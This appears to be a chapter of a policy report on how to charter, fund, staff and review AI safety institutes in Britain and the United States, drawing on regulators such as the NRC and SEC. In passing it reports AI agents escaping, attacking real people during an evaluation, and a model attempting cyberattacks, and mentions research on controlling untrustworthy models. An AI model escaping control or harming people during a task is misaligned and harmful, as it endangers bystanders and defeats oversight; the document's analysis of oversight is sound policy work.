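1. The Institute's purpose is to discover serious dangers from artificial intelligence, including dangers that nobody has yet identified, early enough for the government and the public to act. This purpose takes priority over the Institute's other duties.
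2. Any list of dangers in this Act or in a minister's direction gives examples only. Every such list lapses after two years unless the Institute publishes a new one and explains what it has added and removed.
3. If the Institute or a minister decides to stop work on a danger, the Institute must publish the decision within 30 days, with the reasons and the name of the body that will watch that danger instead. If no body will, the Institute must say so.

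The first clause is the hardest to enforce, because a court can tell whether staff published a decision within 30 days but not whether they looked hard enough for unknown dangers. Staff can also use a broad purpose to justify almost any project, so the clause covers only serious dangers.

The third clause would probably make more practical difference. Under it, Howard Lutnick would have had to name who was taking over the risks the American institute dropped when he renamed it in 2025, or admit that nobody was. But a charter can't ensure that the named successor does the work. Kyle's promise that others would deal with bias would have met the rule on paper, although his department closed the following year.

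### Which department?

The House bill would keep the institute in NIST and allow the commerce secretary to study moving it elsewhere in the department or making it its own agency. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed putting it outside Commerce, in the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon. They worry that Commerce exists mainly to promote economic growth.

Other possible homes for the institute have conflicts of interest as well. The Energy Department has expertise in national security, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies that it would presumably like to keep. The Pentagon buys AI systems and would be testing its own suppliers. The institute could instead be independent, like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. Congress took the board out of the Transportation Department in 1975 so that it could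 criticise the department freely. But a separate agency needs its own lawyers, accountants and secure offices, which would use up a good part of a $15 million budget.

NIST has the advantage of a long reputation for careful measurement and no power over the companies. The history of American meat inspection suggests that an agency's department matters less than having a leader willing to act. Moving the institute therefore seems less urgent than giving it rights it would keep in any department.

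A charter should separate the job of setting a standard from the job of deciding who meets it. Under President Trump's order of June 2026, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set a classified threshold for dangerous hacking ability and also decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside to catch mistakes. It recommends that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work. This would cause some delay, and the centres would still depend on the Pentagon for their contracts.

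### A right to models and information

A legal right to examine models would free testers from the kind of dependence that distorted audits in Gujarat. The EU's AI Office has such a right, backed by fines, but an institute could have this right without becoming a regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board can demand records after a crash but can only recommend changes.

Compelling companies to cooperate might reduce the informal help that the institute gets from their engineers, if lawyers let the engineers provide only what the law requires. A British legal right to compel cooperation also would not have solved the problem of autumn 2026, because American companies would have had to choose between British law and the wishes of the White House.

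None of the three bills would let the institute demand models from companies, and two would restrict how officials use what companies volunteer. The House bill would bar every American government, federal or local, from using the information to regulate the company's related activities. This would encourage companies to be frank, but if testers found a dangerous flaw, regulators might have to discover it again before acting. The Senate bill would let companies decide which of their material is confidential, and only the company and the institute could see that material. Read literally, this could stop the institute from showing the rest of the government the evidence for a warning.

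Under the draft Great American AI Act, the institute would license private auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire one but could ignore the auditor's advice. If companies also choose and pay their auditors, lawmakers will have copied the arrangement that failed in Gujarat rather than the one that worked there.

### What it may investigate and publish

Under the House bill, the director "may" publish an evaluation but could not include information from a company without its consent. Permission to publish is little protection in a government that has already told the institute to stop publishing. Whether an agency uses this kind of discretion, which the Food Standards Agency also has, depends on the courage of whoever is in charge, because that person would be choosing to embarrass somebody.

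A duty to publish removes the director's choice about whether to publish. If the law requires a report within, say, 60 days of a model's release, neither the minister nor the company can reasonably blame the director for issuing it. Officials who want to avoid blame would then have a reason to publish, because people would notice a missed deadline.

A narrow security exception would let the institute withhold only details that would give real help to someone trying to cause serious harm. The institute would still have to publish its conclusion, tell a legislative committee what it had left out, and reconsider each omission every six months. A general exception for "national security" could cover nearly everything the institute tests. Companies would probably share less with an institute that had to publish, which is another reason to combine the duty to publish with a right to demand models.

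An institute also needs permission to open inquiries that nobody has requested. British law gives the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the official economic forecasts, "complete discretion" in how it does its job. The American House bill would usefully let the director send assessments straight to the White House's national security and science advisers, but legislators should get them too. Staff may waste some time on inquiries that lead nowhere, but explicit permission would protect them from the charge of exceeding their charter, a complaint that helped to close the Office of Technology Assessment.

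### Money over several years

Proposals for raising the $10 million a year that the American institute gets from Congress differ widely:

| Source | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| House bill, fiscal 2027–2032 | $20 million |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited institute | $26 million |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped institute | $84 million |
| Draft Great American AI Act, fiscal 2027–2029 | $100 million |

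The House bill would authorise less than the president requested. Transformer attributes this to a House rule that limits how much new bills can authorise. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Obernolte thinks the institute needs nearly $100 million and offered an amendment for that amount, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right figure. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has also said the institute could use more money.

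The think tank IFP gives the most detailed estimate, $84 million. About $52 million of that would pay for four kinds of work, the largest being the development of tests and standards. The rest covers support staff, contractors, computing and other costs. IFP assumes that finished tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", so the engineers who built them can move to other work. But AI tests have recently stopped being useful within months, so $84 million is probably too low for what IFP has in mind.

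IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. That looks much too high. The British institute's £66 million is about 0.005% of Britain's roughly £1.3 trillion in public spending, and the same share of a $7 trillion federal budget is about $350 million.

A six-year authorisation doesn't guarantee six years of money, because Congress still decides each year how much to provide. Fixing the institute's funding for several years would make it harder for a minister to punish it for an unwelcome report by cutting its next budget. But it would also give legislators less control if the institute did poor work.

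Charging the industry fees might help an institute avoid budget fights, but these have created problems for American regulators. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted deadlines in exchange for its fees, and the NRC earns more from a slow review than from a quick one. If governments want companies to pay, it would be safer to set a levy by a formula in law and have the treasury collect it, since a company couldn't reduce it by complaining about a test. The institute would still have some financial interest in the industry's growth.

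Funding the institute through donations would be worse. A bill called the EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work. IFP suggests that the foundation pay for fellowships and partnerships, while public money funds the institute's core work. That limit is sensible, but a company that pays for a tester's fellowship may still expect favorable treatment in return.

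### Can the law protect the director?

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. By statute, a president could remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump alleged none of these. One of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

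In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal since 1935. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must therefore be free to dismiss the officials who exercise it. The FTC exercises it by making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them for the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. These presumably include the members of the NRC, who write rules and license reactors.

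The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, the court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, could stay in her job while her case continues, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The justices based the exception on the history of central banking, so it wouldn't help an AI institute.

A more useful gap concerns bodies that don't use executive power. Roberts cited an earlier case in which the court had suggested that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" might only help Congress make laws. An institute that only tests and reports might qualify, especially if it worked for Congress, as the GAO, the government's auditor, does. Its case would be much weaker if it were inside the Commerce Department.

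Giving the institute a right to demand models from companies would further weaken the case for protecting its director from dismissal, because Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power when it carries out the law against private parties. American lawmakers may therefore have to choose between an institute that can compel companies and a director whom the president can't dismiss at will. Compulsory access seems more valuable, because every later director would inherit it and a protected director without access to models could do very little.

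Congress might still try to protect a lower-ranking director from being fired. Under the House bill, the commerce secretary would appoint the director, who might then count as an "inferior officer", someone with limited authority under a more senior official. In 1988 the court ruled seven to one that Congress could protect one such official, an independent prosecutor, according to *A President Unbound*. The Congressional Research Service thinks the new ruling casts doubt on that kind of protection too. The House bill includes no such protection and sets no fixed term, so the White House could remove the next director as quickly as it removed Collin Burns.

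Congress can still require the Senate to confirm the director, which might discourage a president from choosing a loyalist but could leave the post empty for months. If the institute is a commission, Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority before it acts, which would suit a slow regulator better than a laboratory with a week to test a model. Congress could also require written reasons for a dismissal. Presidents must already give 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, but Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without doing so.

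Britain has no such constitutional obstacle. The head of the National Audit Office serves a single ten-year term and can be removed only at the request of both houses of Parliament. Parliament could give the same protection to the head of the AI Security Institute.

### The case against strong independence

The best argument for political control is that voters can't remove an agency's director, but they can remove the president or minister who appointed one. Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also argued that freeing an agency from the president often just makes it more obedient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the ruling lets a president defy the laws Congress has passed.

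Independence can also reduce an institute's influence. The British institute, with its close ties to the prime minister, seems to have had more influence than the American one had in the dispute over Mythos. Comparing two institutes can't prove that closeness was the reason, especially since the British one also had several times as much money. But Elliott's criticism of the Food Standards Agency as isolated also suggests that independence can reduce influence.

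These arguments apply much more strongly to decisions than to findings. Elected politicians should decide whether to restrict a model, and they may reasonably tell an institute which dangers worry them most. They have no good claim to decide what a test found or whether the public hears about it. A charter could therefore let ministers assign the institute additional work through published written requests, while leaving its methods, conclusions and publications to the staff. Ministers would still see every report first and could keep the director as an adviser.

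A fixed charter can also limit an institute to the dangers that seemed important when legislators wrote it. A charter from 2023 might well have required tests for bias and biological weapons but left out AI agents that attack strangers during an evaluation. Independence would then make the problem worse, because no minister could correct the list. The sample clauses reduce this risk, but legislators who write broad clauses today may still misjudge which powers the institute will need in ten years.

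### What should expire?

The House bill would end the institute's legal authority five years after the bill became law. An expiry date guards against a useless institute surviving because nobody bothers to close it, and it forces legislators to review the law. But as the deadline approached, staff would have strong reasons to avoid angering companies or politicians and to collect impressive numbers. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies are most likely to be terminated at about five years old, even without a deadline.

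A gentler kind of sunset clause lets an agency's authorisation expire without closing the agency. Congress's authorisation for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, ran out in 2013, but the commission carried on for years because Congress kept funding it. This approach avoids a sudden closure, but the example also shows how easily legislators can ignore a renewal date.

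An expiry date would be better placed on an AI institute's list of priorities than on the institute itself. The House bill gives officials 180 days to define which AI systems the institute covers, then has them update the definition whenever the director thinks it appropriate. A busy director could leave it unchanged for years. If the list expired every two years, as in the second sample clause, staff would have to justify keeping each familiar danger on the list and adding any new ones, without also having to defend the institute's existence.

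## How should an AI safety institute be staffed?

An institute's right to examine models is of little use without staff who can find problems in them. Many of the best people for this work have worked for the companies that build frontier models, and most could earn far more there. An institute that refuses to hire them will miss many problems, but hiring them means dealing with their old loyalties, their shares and their hopes for the next job.

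### Pay and recruitment

Staff below senior leadership at the British institute can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000). The Star reports that many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty".

Even this pay depends on a special allowance. An early job advert for the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, offered £85,000 to £135,000, and about half of that was the allowance rather than base salary. The institute's June 2026 advert, *Director AISI*, lists a salary starting at £100,000, so the person running an organisation of about 200 people could earn less than some of its engineers.

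Ordinary American civil service salaries are capped at just under $200,000, close to the British maximum. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* that the American institute also looks for guest researchers and works with nonprofits. A guest researcher's home institution usually keeps paying their salary, which saves the institute money but leaves the researcher answerable to another employer.

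British law normally requires the civil service to hire on merit after a fair and open competition. But AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which enforces the hiring rules, therefore gave the institute "class approvals". The two bodies agree in advance which kinds of role the institute may fill and how it will assess candidates. The institute can then make temporary appointments without seeking approval for each one, but must report them afterwards.

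The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 of the institute's better-paid recruits in a single six-month return. All 15, including the heads of testing and alignment, have 24-month temporary appointments.

The exemption seems worth having, since candidates still go through several technical interviews. But hiring without an open competition favours people the staff already know, who may share their blind spots. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the institute and became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he recalls assuming that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which he partly blames on his "AI lab blinders". He now thinks the companies' safety teams choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. An institute that recruited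 only from those teams would probably choose from the same range.

### Who leaves, and where they go

Neither institute appears to publish a turnover rate, so the best evidence is what has happened to its leaders.

| Leader | Job | Came from | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | British chief scientist | Google DeepMind | New research nonprofit |
| Jade Leung | British chief technology officer | OpenAI | Institute's vice-chair, and a part-time post at Stanford |
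| Adam Beaumont | British interim director | GCHQ | GCHQ |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First American director | Biden White House | Anthropic |

Leung gave up her full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). UKTN reported Beaumont's return to GCHQ in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

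Only Kelly went to an AI company, and four people are too few to show how often testers make that move. The British institute's more immediate problem seems to be losing experience, since three of its leaders left their posts in one year. The new director's post has a minimum stay of three years, but the advert describes this as "an expectation only". In Washington, Chris Fall resigned after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), and the White House had removed his predecessor within days.

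### Does the hope of an industry job make officials softer?

Officials who want to work in industry can try to earn a job by doing companies favours or by showing their skill. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tested which mattered more at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. It followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007.

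Lawyers at the SEC who later joined firms that defend companies against it tended to be tougher while they were there, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012). They were more likely to refer a case for criminal prosecution or name a chief executive as a defendant. If favours mattered more, these lawyers should have been gentler. The main exception was some sign of favours among lawyers who worked in Washington.

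According to Accounting Today's *SEC Revolving Door Not a Problem, Study Finds*, the researchers accepted that their results describe only average outcomes. In The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, Michael Smallberg of the watchdog POGO doubted that one study could track every effect of these job moves. His doubt was reasonable, because the study's 284 cases wouldn't include one that a lawyer quietly dropped before it reached court.

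Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found the opposite at the US patent office, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Examiners granted roughly 15% more patents to firms that later hired them. The extra patents attracted fewer citations from later patents, a sign of lower quality, and the leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring, so it is unlikely that examiners simply went to work for firms with better applications. Examiners were also lenient to other firms near their later employer, as if trying to please everyone who might offer them a job in that city.

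The two results may differ because the employers want different things. A law firm that defends companies needs people who can win in court, and an SEC lawyer shows that ability by being tough. A patent examiner gains much less by rejecting an application. AI testers are a bit like both. Breaking a model's safeguards demonstrates a skill that AI companies pay for, so the hope of a job should encourage testers to look hard for flaws. Publicising the flaws demonstrates little more skill and annoys the company. If that's right, the prospect of industry jobs threatens what an institute publishes more than what it finds, though nobody has tested this.

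The 24-month appointments could make things worse, since staff on them will soon need another job. Leaver's finding that electricity regulators with shorter terms were more lenient supports this concern, but the terms in that study were mostly five or six years, so it is weak evidence about two-year posts.

### Waiting periods, shares and recusal

A cooling-off period restricts what former officials can do for a time after they leave. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, joined a large law firm, he couldn't appear before the SEC on its clients' behalf for a year. But he could probably still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out. Other former staff didn't have to wait at all. Over five years they filed 789 notices that they intended to represent companies before the SEC, some within days of leaving, according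 to Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?*

A tester who leaves an AI institute for a company knows the institute's private test questions, and the company could use that knowledge to train a model to pass. A ban on contacting old colleagues wouldn't do much to prevent this. Barring the tester from taking the job for a year would, but it would put off recruits, because two years at £145,000 followed by an unpaid year averages about £97,000 a year. Six months' paid leave before the new job would cost the institute £72,500 and give it time to replace the tests the person had seen.

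Bans on shareholdings are easier to defend, because somebody with shares in a company gains when the institute finds no problems with its models. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he sold this stake and two others that conflicted with the job. He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he started, so he gained nothing from any later rise. He did not sell a fourth stake, in Stability AI, but arranged to make no personal profit from it. This arrangement is a good model for new staff who own shares in private companies, which are often hard to sell.

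It can also be a lot to ask. Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion, 225 times as much. Each early share would have gained less because the company issued new ones, but the gain would still have been very large.

Recusal means staying out of decisions where you have a conflict. Hogarth still works for Plural, an investment firm, and stays out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. That may be enough for a chair. It works badly for testers, because only a few companies build frontier models, and a former Google engineer who recused herself from testing Google's models would be avoiding the ones she understood best. She could instead test them while someone else decided the report's conclusions.

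Secondees, who work for the institute on loan from another employer, are riskier because they expect to go back. Other regulators accept that risk. Britain's competition authority borrowed 12 lawyers from private firms for between five and eight months, according to the Commission's list. An AI institute could more safely borrow people from universities and intelligence agencies, and keep anyone on loan from an AI company away from models made by that company or its rivals.

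### Rotating inspectors

The NRC has long limited its resident inspectors to seven years at any one nuclear plant. These inspectors see the same employees every day and often live nearby. The limit is meant to move them on before friendships with those employees make them loyal to the plant. A newcomer may also question something the last inspector had got used to.

Because of rotation, the NRC loses experienced people who don't want to move their families, and each new inspector has to learn the plant. Rotation also wouldn't have been enough at Davis-Besse, where inspectors saw signs of corrosion but didn't know what they meant. A replacement would have helped only if he had seen acid damage somewhere else.

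An AI institute could rotate people more cheaply, since nobody would need to move house. A tester might spend 18 months on one company's models, working alongside a successor for the last few weeks, and then switch to another company's. A 24-month appointment would leave only six months for the second company, so rotation needs longer contracts.

### Protecting people who disagree

Before Three Mile Island, an NRC inspector had to go directly to two commissioners to be heard. The agency's staff now have two formal ways to object.

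Non-concurrence lets employees object to a decision before managers make it. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can refuse to approve it and write down why. The managers have to reply in writing, and the objection stays on file with the document.

An employee can file a differing professional opinion to challenge a position the agency has already taken. A small panel of people who weren't involved, usually including someone the employee suggested, studies the objection. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal.

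Michael Peck, a resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, thought the reactors should shut down until their owner could show that they would withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. He filed a non-concurrence in 2012 and a differing professional opinion in 2013, and lost his final appeal in 2014. The reactors kept running, but outsiders can read his argument and the NRC's answer and judge for themselves.

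Few people use these procedures, partly out of fear. In a typical year in the 2010s, the NRC's staff of more than 3,000 filed a handful of differing opinions and rather more non-concurrences. The NRC forbids retaliation, but in surveys and internal reviews some employees have said that dissenting hurt their appraisals or chances of promotion, and others have said they kept quiet because they expected it to. The belief that dissent hurts careers is enough to silence people, though some may be wrong about why they missed a promotion. In 2016 seven NRC engineers who were worried about an electrical fault petitioned their own agency as private citizens, which suggests they had little faith in the internal procedures.

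Neither AI institute appears to have published a comparable procedure. The simplest version would let any tester attach a signed page of dissent for everyone who receives the report. In an organisation of 200 people, outsiders should probably review longer disputes.

### Making room to look for new dangers

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is a reason to give the search for new dangers to people whose careers don't depend on how much measurable work they produce. The NRC tried something like this after Three Mile Island, when it gave the study of operating data to an office separate from the one that licensed reactors. It abolished that office in 1999, soon after Senator Domenici's budget threat, and divided the work among other offices. Three years later, workers found the corrosion hole at Davis-Besse. Nobody can show that the old office would have caught the corrosion, but managers had found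 it easy to cut a team whose successes were hard to measure.

A search team therefore needs a budget that managers can't quietly spend on something else. The Food Standards Agency's 10% reserve for unidentified risks is a precedent, although it covered only food samples. The same share of the British AI institute's £66 million a year would be £6.6 million.

The British institute and DARPA, the American defence research agency, also use fixed-term posts. DARPA's programme managers usually stay for three to five years. Fixed terms keep bringing in new ideas, but two years is short for someone who may need the first year to work out what the danger is. A single five-year term would suit a search team better.

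Rotating staff between testing and search is only a proposal for AI institutes. Irving's job changed in roughly this way, from about 80% narrow technical work to about 80% broad advice across most of the research teams. He explains that testing and search differ because testers can attack defences that companies already have, as with biological misuse. When the institute began studying how to control an untrustworthy model, no company had such defences, so staff had to build simulated ones to attack. A tester who spent six months on search would learn to work without a ready-made target, and the search team would hear about odd results that didn't fit any test.

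Promoting staff for early warnings, including reasonable ones that prove wrong, is also mostly a proposal. The closest working example may be in American aviation, where pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty but aren't promoted for reporting. In *Careers*, the AI Security Institute asks for people who "track what moves decisions and drop work that doesn't". That's sensible for most jobs but wrong for this one, because a danger nobody has recognised isn't affecting any decisions yet.

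Most early warnings worth investigating will be false alarms. Suppose it costs £50,000 to investigate a warning, and catching a real danger early saves £5 million. Investigating a warning with a 5% chance of being right would save £250,000 on average, five times the cost, even though 19 out of 20 such warnings would be false. If a manager marked staff down for each false alarm, they would soon stop reporting warnings.

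Rewarding every warning would be just as bad, because staff would issue too many. Staff could instead write down how likely they think the danger is and what evidence would change their minds. Colleagues from another team would then grade the reasoning before anyone knew whether the warning was correct.

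## Who should review an AI safety institute, and by what tests?

An institute can have a sound charter and able staff and still spend years testing for the wrong dangers. Its managers may not notice, because the tests they run are going well, so somebody outside the institute has to check. Governments already have several kinds of reviewer, but most look for waste, broken rules or the cause of a crash, and few ask whether an agency is watching for the right dangers.

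### The reviewers on offer

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | What it can see | Must it publish? | Must anyone reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inspector general | The president and Senate, in large departments | The department's records and staff | Yes, except secrets | At Commerce, with an action plan within 60 days |
| National auditor | US: the president and Senate. UK: the monarch, on a vote of the Commons | Records it needs for an audit | Usually does | US: the agency, within 180 days. UK: the government, if a committee takes up the report |
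| Legislative committee | The legislature | What witnesses provide, though it can demand more | No, but usually does | UK: by convention, within two months. US: no |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Licence applications and the staff's reviews | Yes, on licence applications | No, though staff usually do |
| International nuclear peer review | The International Atomic Energy Agency, once a country invites it | What the host shows | Only if the host agrees | No |
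| US National Transportation Safety Board | The president and Senate | Wreckage, records and witnesses | Yes | The transportation secretary, within 90 days |

An inspector general audits a department from inside and reports to both its head and Congress. The Commerce Department's inspector general recently examined how NIST, the American AI institute's parent, manages a widely used database of software flaws. *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that NIST had neither cleared its backlog of unprocessed flaws nor kept pace with new submissions. The backlog grew from 13,000 in February 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, according to The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective*. CSO Online reported that NIST accepted the recommendations but objected to the tone.

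The inspector general was right, but the report came out 27 months after the backlog reached 13,000. An AI institute could test several generations of models for the wrong danger in that time. Inspectors general are also easy for a president to remove. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes mass firings, cancelled reports and deleted web pages.

National auditors are safer reviewers because they work for the legislature. Britain's National Audit Office found the gaps in checks for food fraud, though only after the horsemeat scandal. The GAO, its American counterpart, advised the NRC after Davis-Besse on how to spot declining nuclear plants, but the NRC rejected the advice. By law, British auditors can't question the merits of a policy, so they could ask whether the AI Security Institute was achieving its aims, but not whether ministers should have dropped work on bias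 from those aims.

Legislators can ask about anything, but they tend to ask about what is already in the news or costs money. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, Congress's hearings on the offshore drilling regulator were mostly about revenue.

In 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, warned the Atomic Energy Commission about the Fermi 1 reactor. The commission overrode the warning and at first kept it from the public. The dispute led Congress in 1957 to write the committee into law and require it to publish its reports on licence applications. The committee still couldn't stop a licence, but the public could now see when the commission overruled its advice.

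However, the NRC appoints these advisers and controls much of their agenda. President Trump's 2025 order told the NRC to shrink the committee to the minimum the law requires, and the agency narrowed the committee's work in November 2026. A statute doesn't protect an expert board's members from dismissal either. In April 2026 Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which had advised presidents and Congress since 1950, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *House Democrats Condemn Termination of National Science Board Members* (2026).

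Peer reviewers know the work best but may be too polite to criticize it. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of foreign regulators to countries that ask for them. A team that visited Japan in 2007 judged that the nuclear regulator was effectively independent of the officials who promoted nuclear power, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. In 2012, the Japanese parliament's investigators blamed the Fukushima accident on collusion involving the regulator. But when another team recommended more flexible inspections in 2016, Japan changed its law the next year. By then Japan had a new regulator, which was probably more willing to listen because it had a reputation to rebuild.

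Accident investigators who are separate from the regulator can name the regulator as part of the cause. The National Transportation Safety Board did this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) after a fire in the cargo hold of a ValuJet airliner killed 110 people in 1996. After an earlier fire in 1988, the board had asked the FAA to require smoke detectors and extinguishers in such holds. The FAA refused because of the cost and didn't change its mind until 1998. It had to reply to the board's recommendations, but it didn't have to follow them.

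### What review have the institutes had?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full independent audit of how well the British or the American institute does its job.

Parliament has come closest. On the afternoon of 13 October, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former company employees, four AI companies and Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's former chief scientist, before questioning its director, Henry de Zoete, according to the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Because the officials appeared last, MPs could put the critics' points to them.

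Five weeks later the MPs published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's protection. The gaps include having no legal right to examine models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no compulsory incident reporting. The MPs called the institute's work "invaluable". Their list is mainly about what the law lacks, so it is useful for judging the institute's powers but much less useful for judging its performance.

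It also isn't clear who should examine the institute. The House of Commons appointed this committee to examine the business department, but the institute belongs to the Cabinet Office. The chair of a different committee, Chi Onwurah, had already sent the AI minister a letter about OpenAI's escaped agents, published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). With several possible examiners, each may assume that another is doing the detailed work.

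Ministers' answers can lack detail. When Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked about the government's approach to regulating AI, Narayan (2026) replied within a week but mostly referred him to an enclosed newspaper article by the minister. By convention, the government should respond to the ten gaps by about 18 January 2027.

The National Audit Office has concentrated on how public bodies use AI, which is also the focus of *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026). The GAO's recent work is similar. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined how agencies buy AI, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 AI requirements with government-wide effects. Reviews like these would not reveal whether an AI institute was missing a danger.

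The Commerce Department's inspector general can examine any of the department's programmes, including the American institute. But the *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026), from March, lists 23 projects, none about the institute. Laws or funding rules require 11 of them, and auditors choose the rest by risk. The auditors measure their success partly in money, such as the $77 million a year they say the department could have put to better use. An institute with $15 million to spend will seldom look like the biggest risk in a department with a budget of about $11 billion.

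NIST has its own outside advisers. A March 2026 briefing, apparently prepared for them, lists five focus areas for the institute: encouraging the adoption of AI at home, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure use and protecting American AI from adversaries. Discovering new dangers is not on the list, so advisers who judged the institute only against those five aims could approve of its work without asking how well it anticipates such dangers.

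In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, pressed the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, for answers by 1 September about the institute's lost directors and halted publications (Khanna, 2026). He pointed out that the administration's own AI plan had called for the institute to publish, "as appropriate", tests of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, and that the institute had reportedly stopped doing so. The halt hasn't been complete, since in July the American and British institutes issued a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting cyberattacks.

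Members of the minority party in Congress can write letters but usually can't compel replies. Democrats will gain that power in January because they won both houses in November, and Zoe Lofgren is seeking to chair the House science committee, according to House Science Committee Democrats (2026). They could use subpoenas to find out who silenced the institute. They should also examine the quality of its tests, but legislators usually find political quarrels more interesting.

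### Five tests of foresight

A reviewer who wants to know whether an institute still tracks emerging risks could measure:

- the share of serious incidents that the institute had warned about in a dated record
- how long before each incident it gave the warning
- how many of its warnings came to nothing
- the share of staff time spent on dangers that were missing from its list two years earlier
- how often outside testers get the same result when they repeat a random sample of its evaluations

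The first measure depends on what counts as a warning. In May 2026 the British institute reported that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, as Narayan told Parliament. Two months later the institute's own AI agents attacked real people. The May finding was a good reason to worry about hacking, but it wasn't a warning that a test would affect people outside it. A reviewer should count a warning only if it specifies roughly what could happen, to whom and by when.

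Somebody also has to list the AI incidents. In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the institute systematically learns about AI incidents in critical infrastructure, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies still had no general duty to report incidents when the MPs published their list of ten gaps in November. Without such a duty, an institute could seem good at predicting incidents because the ones it missed went unreported.

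False alarms are just as hard to count, because when a company fixes a flaw after a warning, no incident follows and the warning looks wrong. Reviewers should therefore count a warning as correct if they find that the danger was real and somebody averted it.

Random re-testing worked well in the Gujarat audit experiment, but small samples often miss less common faults. If a fifth of an institute's evaluations are wrong, ten random re-tests have an 89% chance of finding at least one. If a twentieth are wrong, the chance is only 40%. The institute would also have to keep its records and arrange to keep access to old models, which companies often change or withdraw.

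### Two invented institutes

Suppose a reviewer examines two institutes over the same two years, in which ten serious incidents occur.

| | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 60 | 15 |
| Reports published | 45 | 12 |
| Incidents it had warned about | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Incidents it had warned about at least three months ahead | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Warnings issued | 5 | 30 |
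| Warnings that came to nothing | 2 | 24 |
| Staff time on dangers not listed two years earlier | 4% | 30% |
| Re-tests that gave the same result | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Institute A would have the better annual report because it tested four times as many models, with slightly more reliable results. People judge real institutes this way too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the British institute "highly effective" because it has found dozens of vulnerabilities, recruited talented staff and built tools that others use. Those are real achievements, but an institute could have all of them and still be examining the wrong things.

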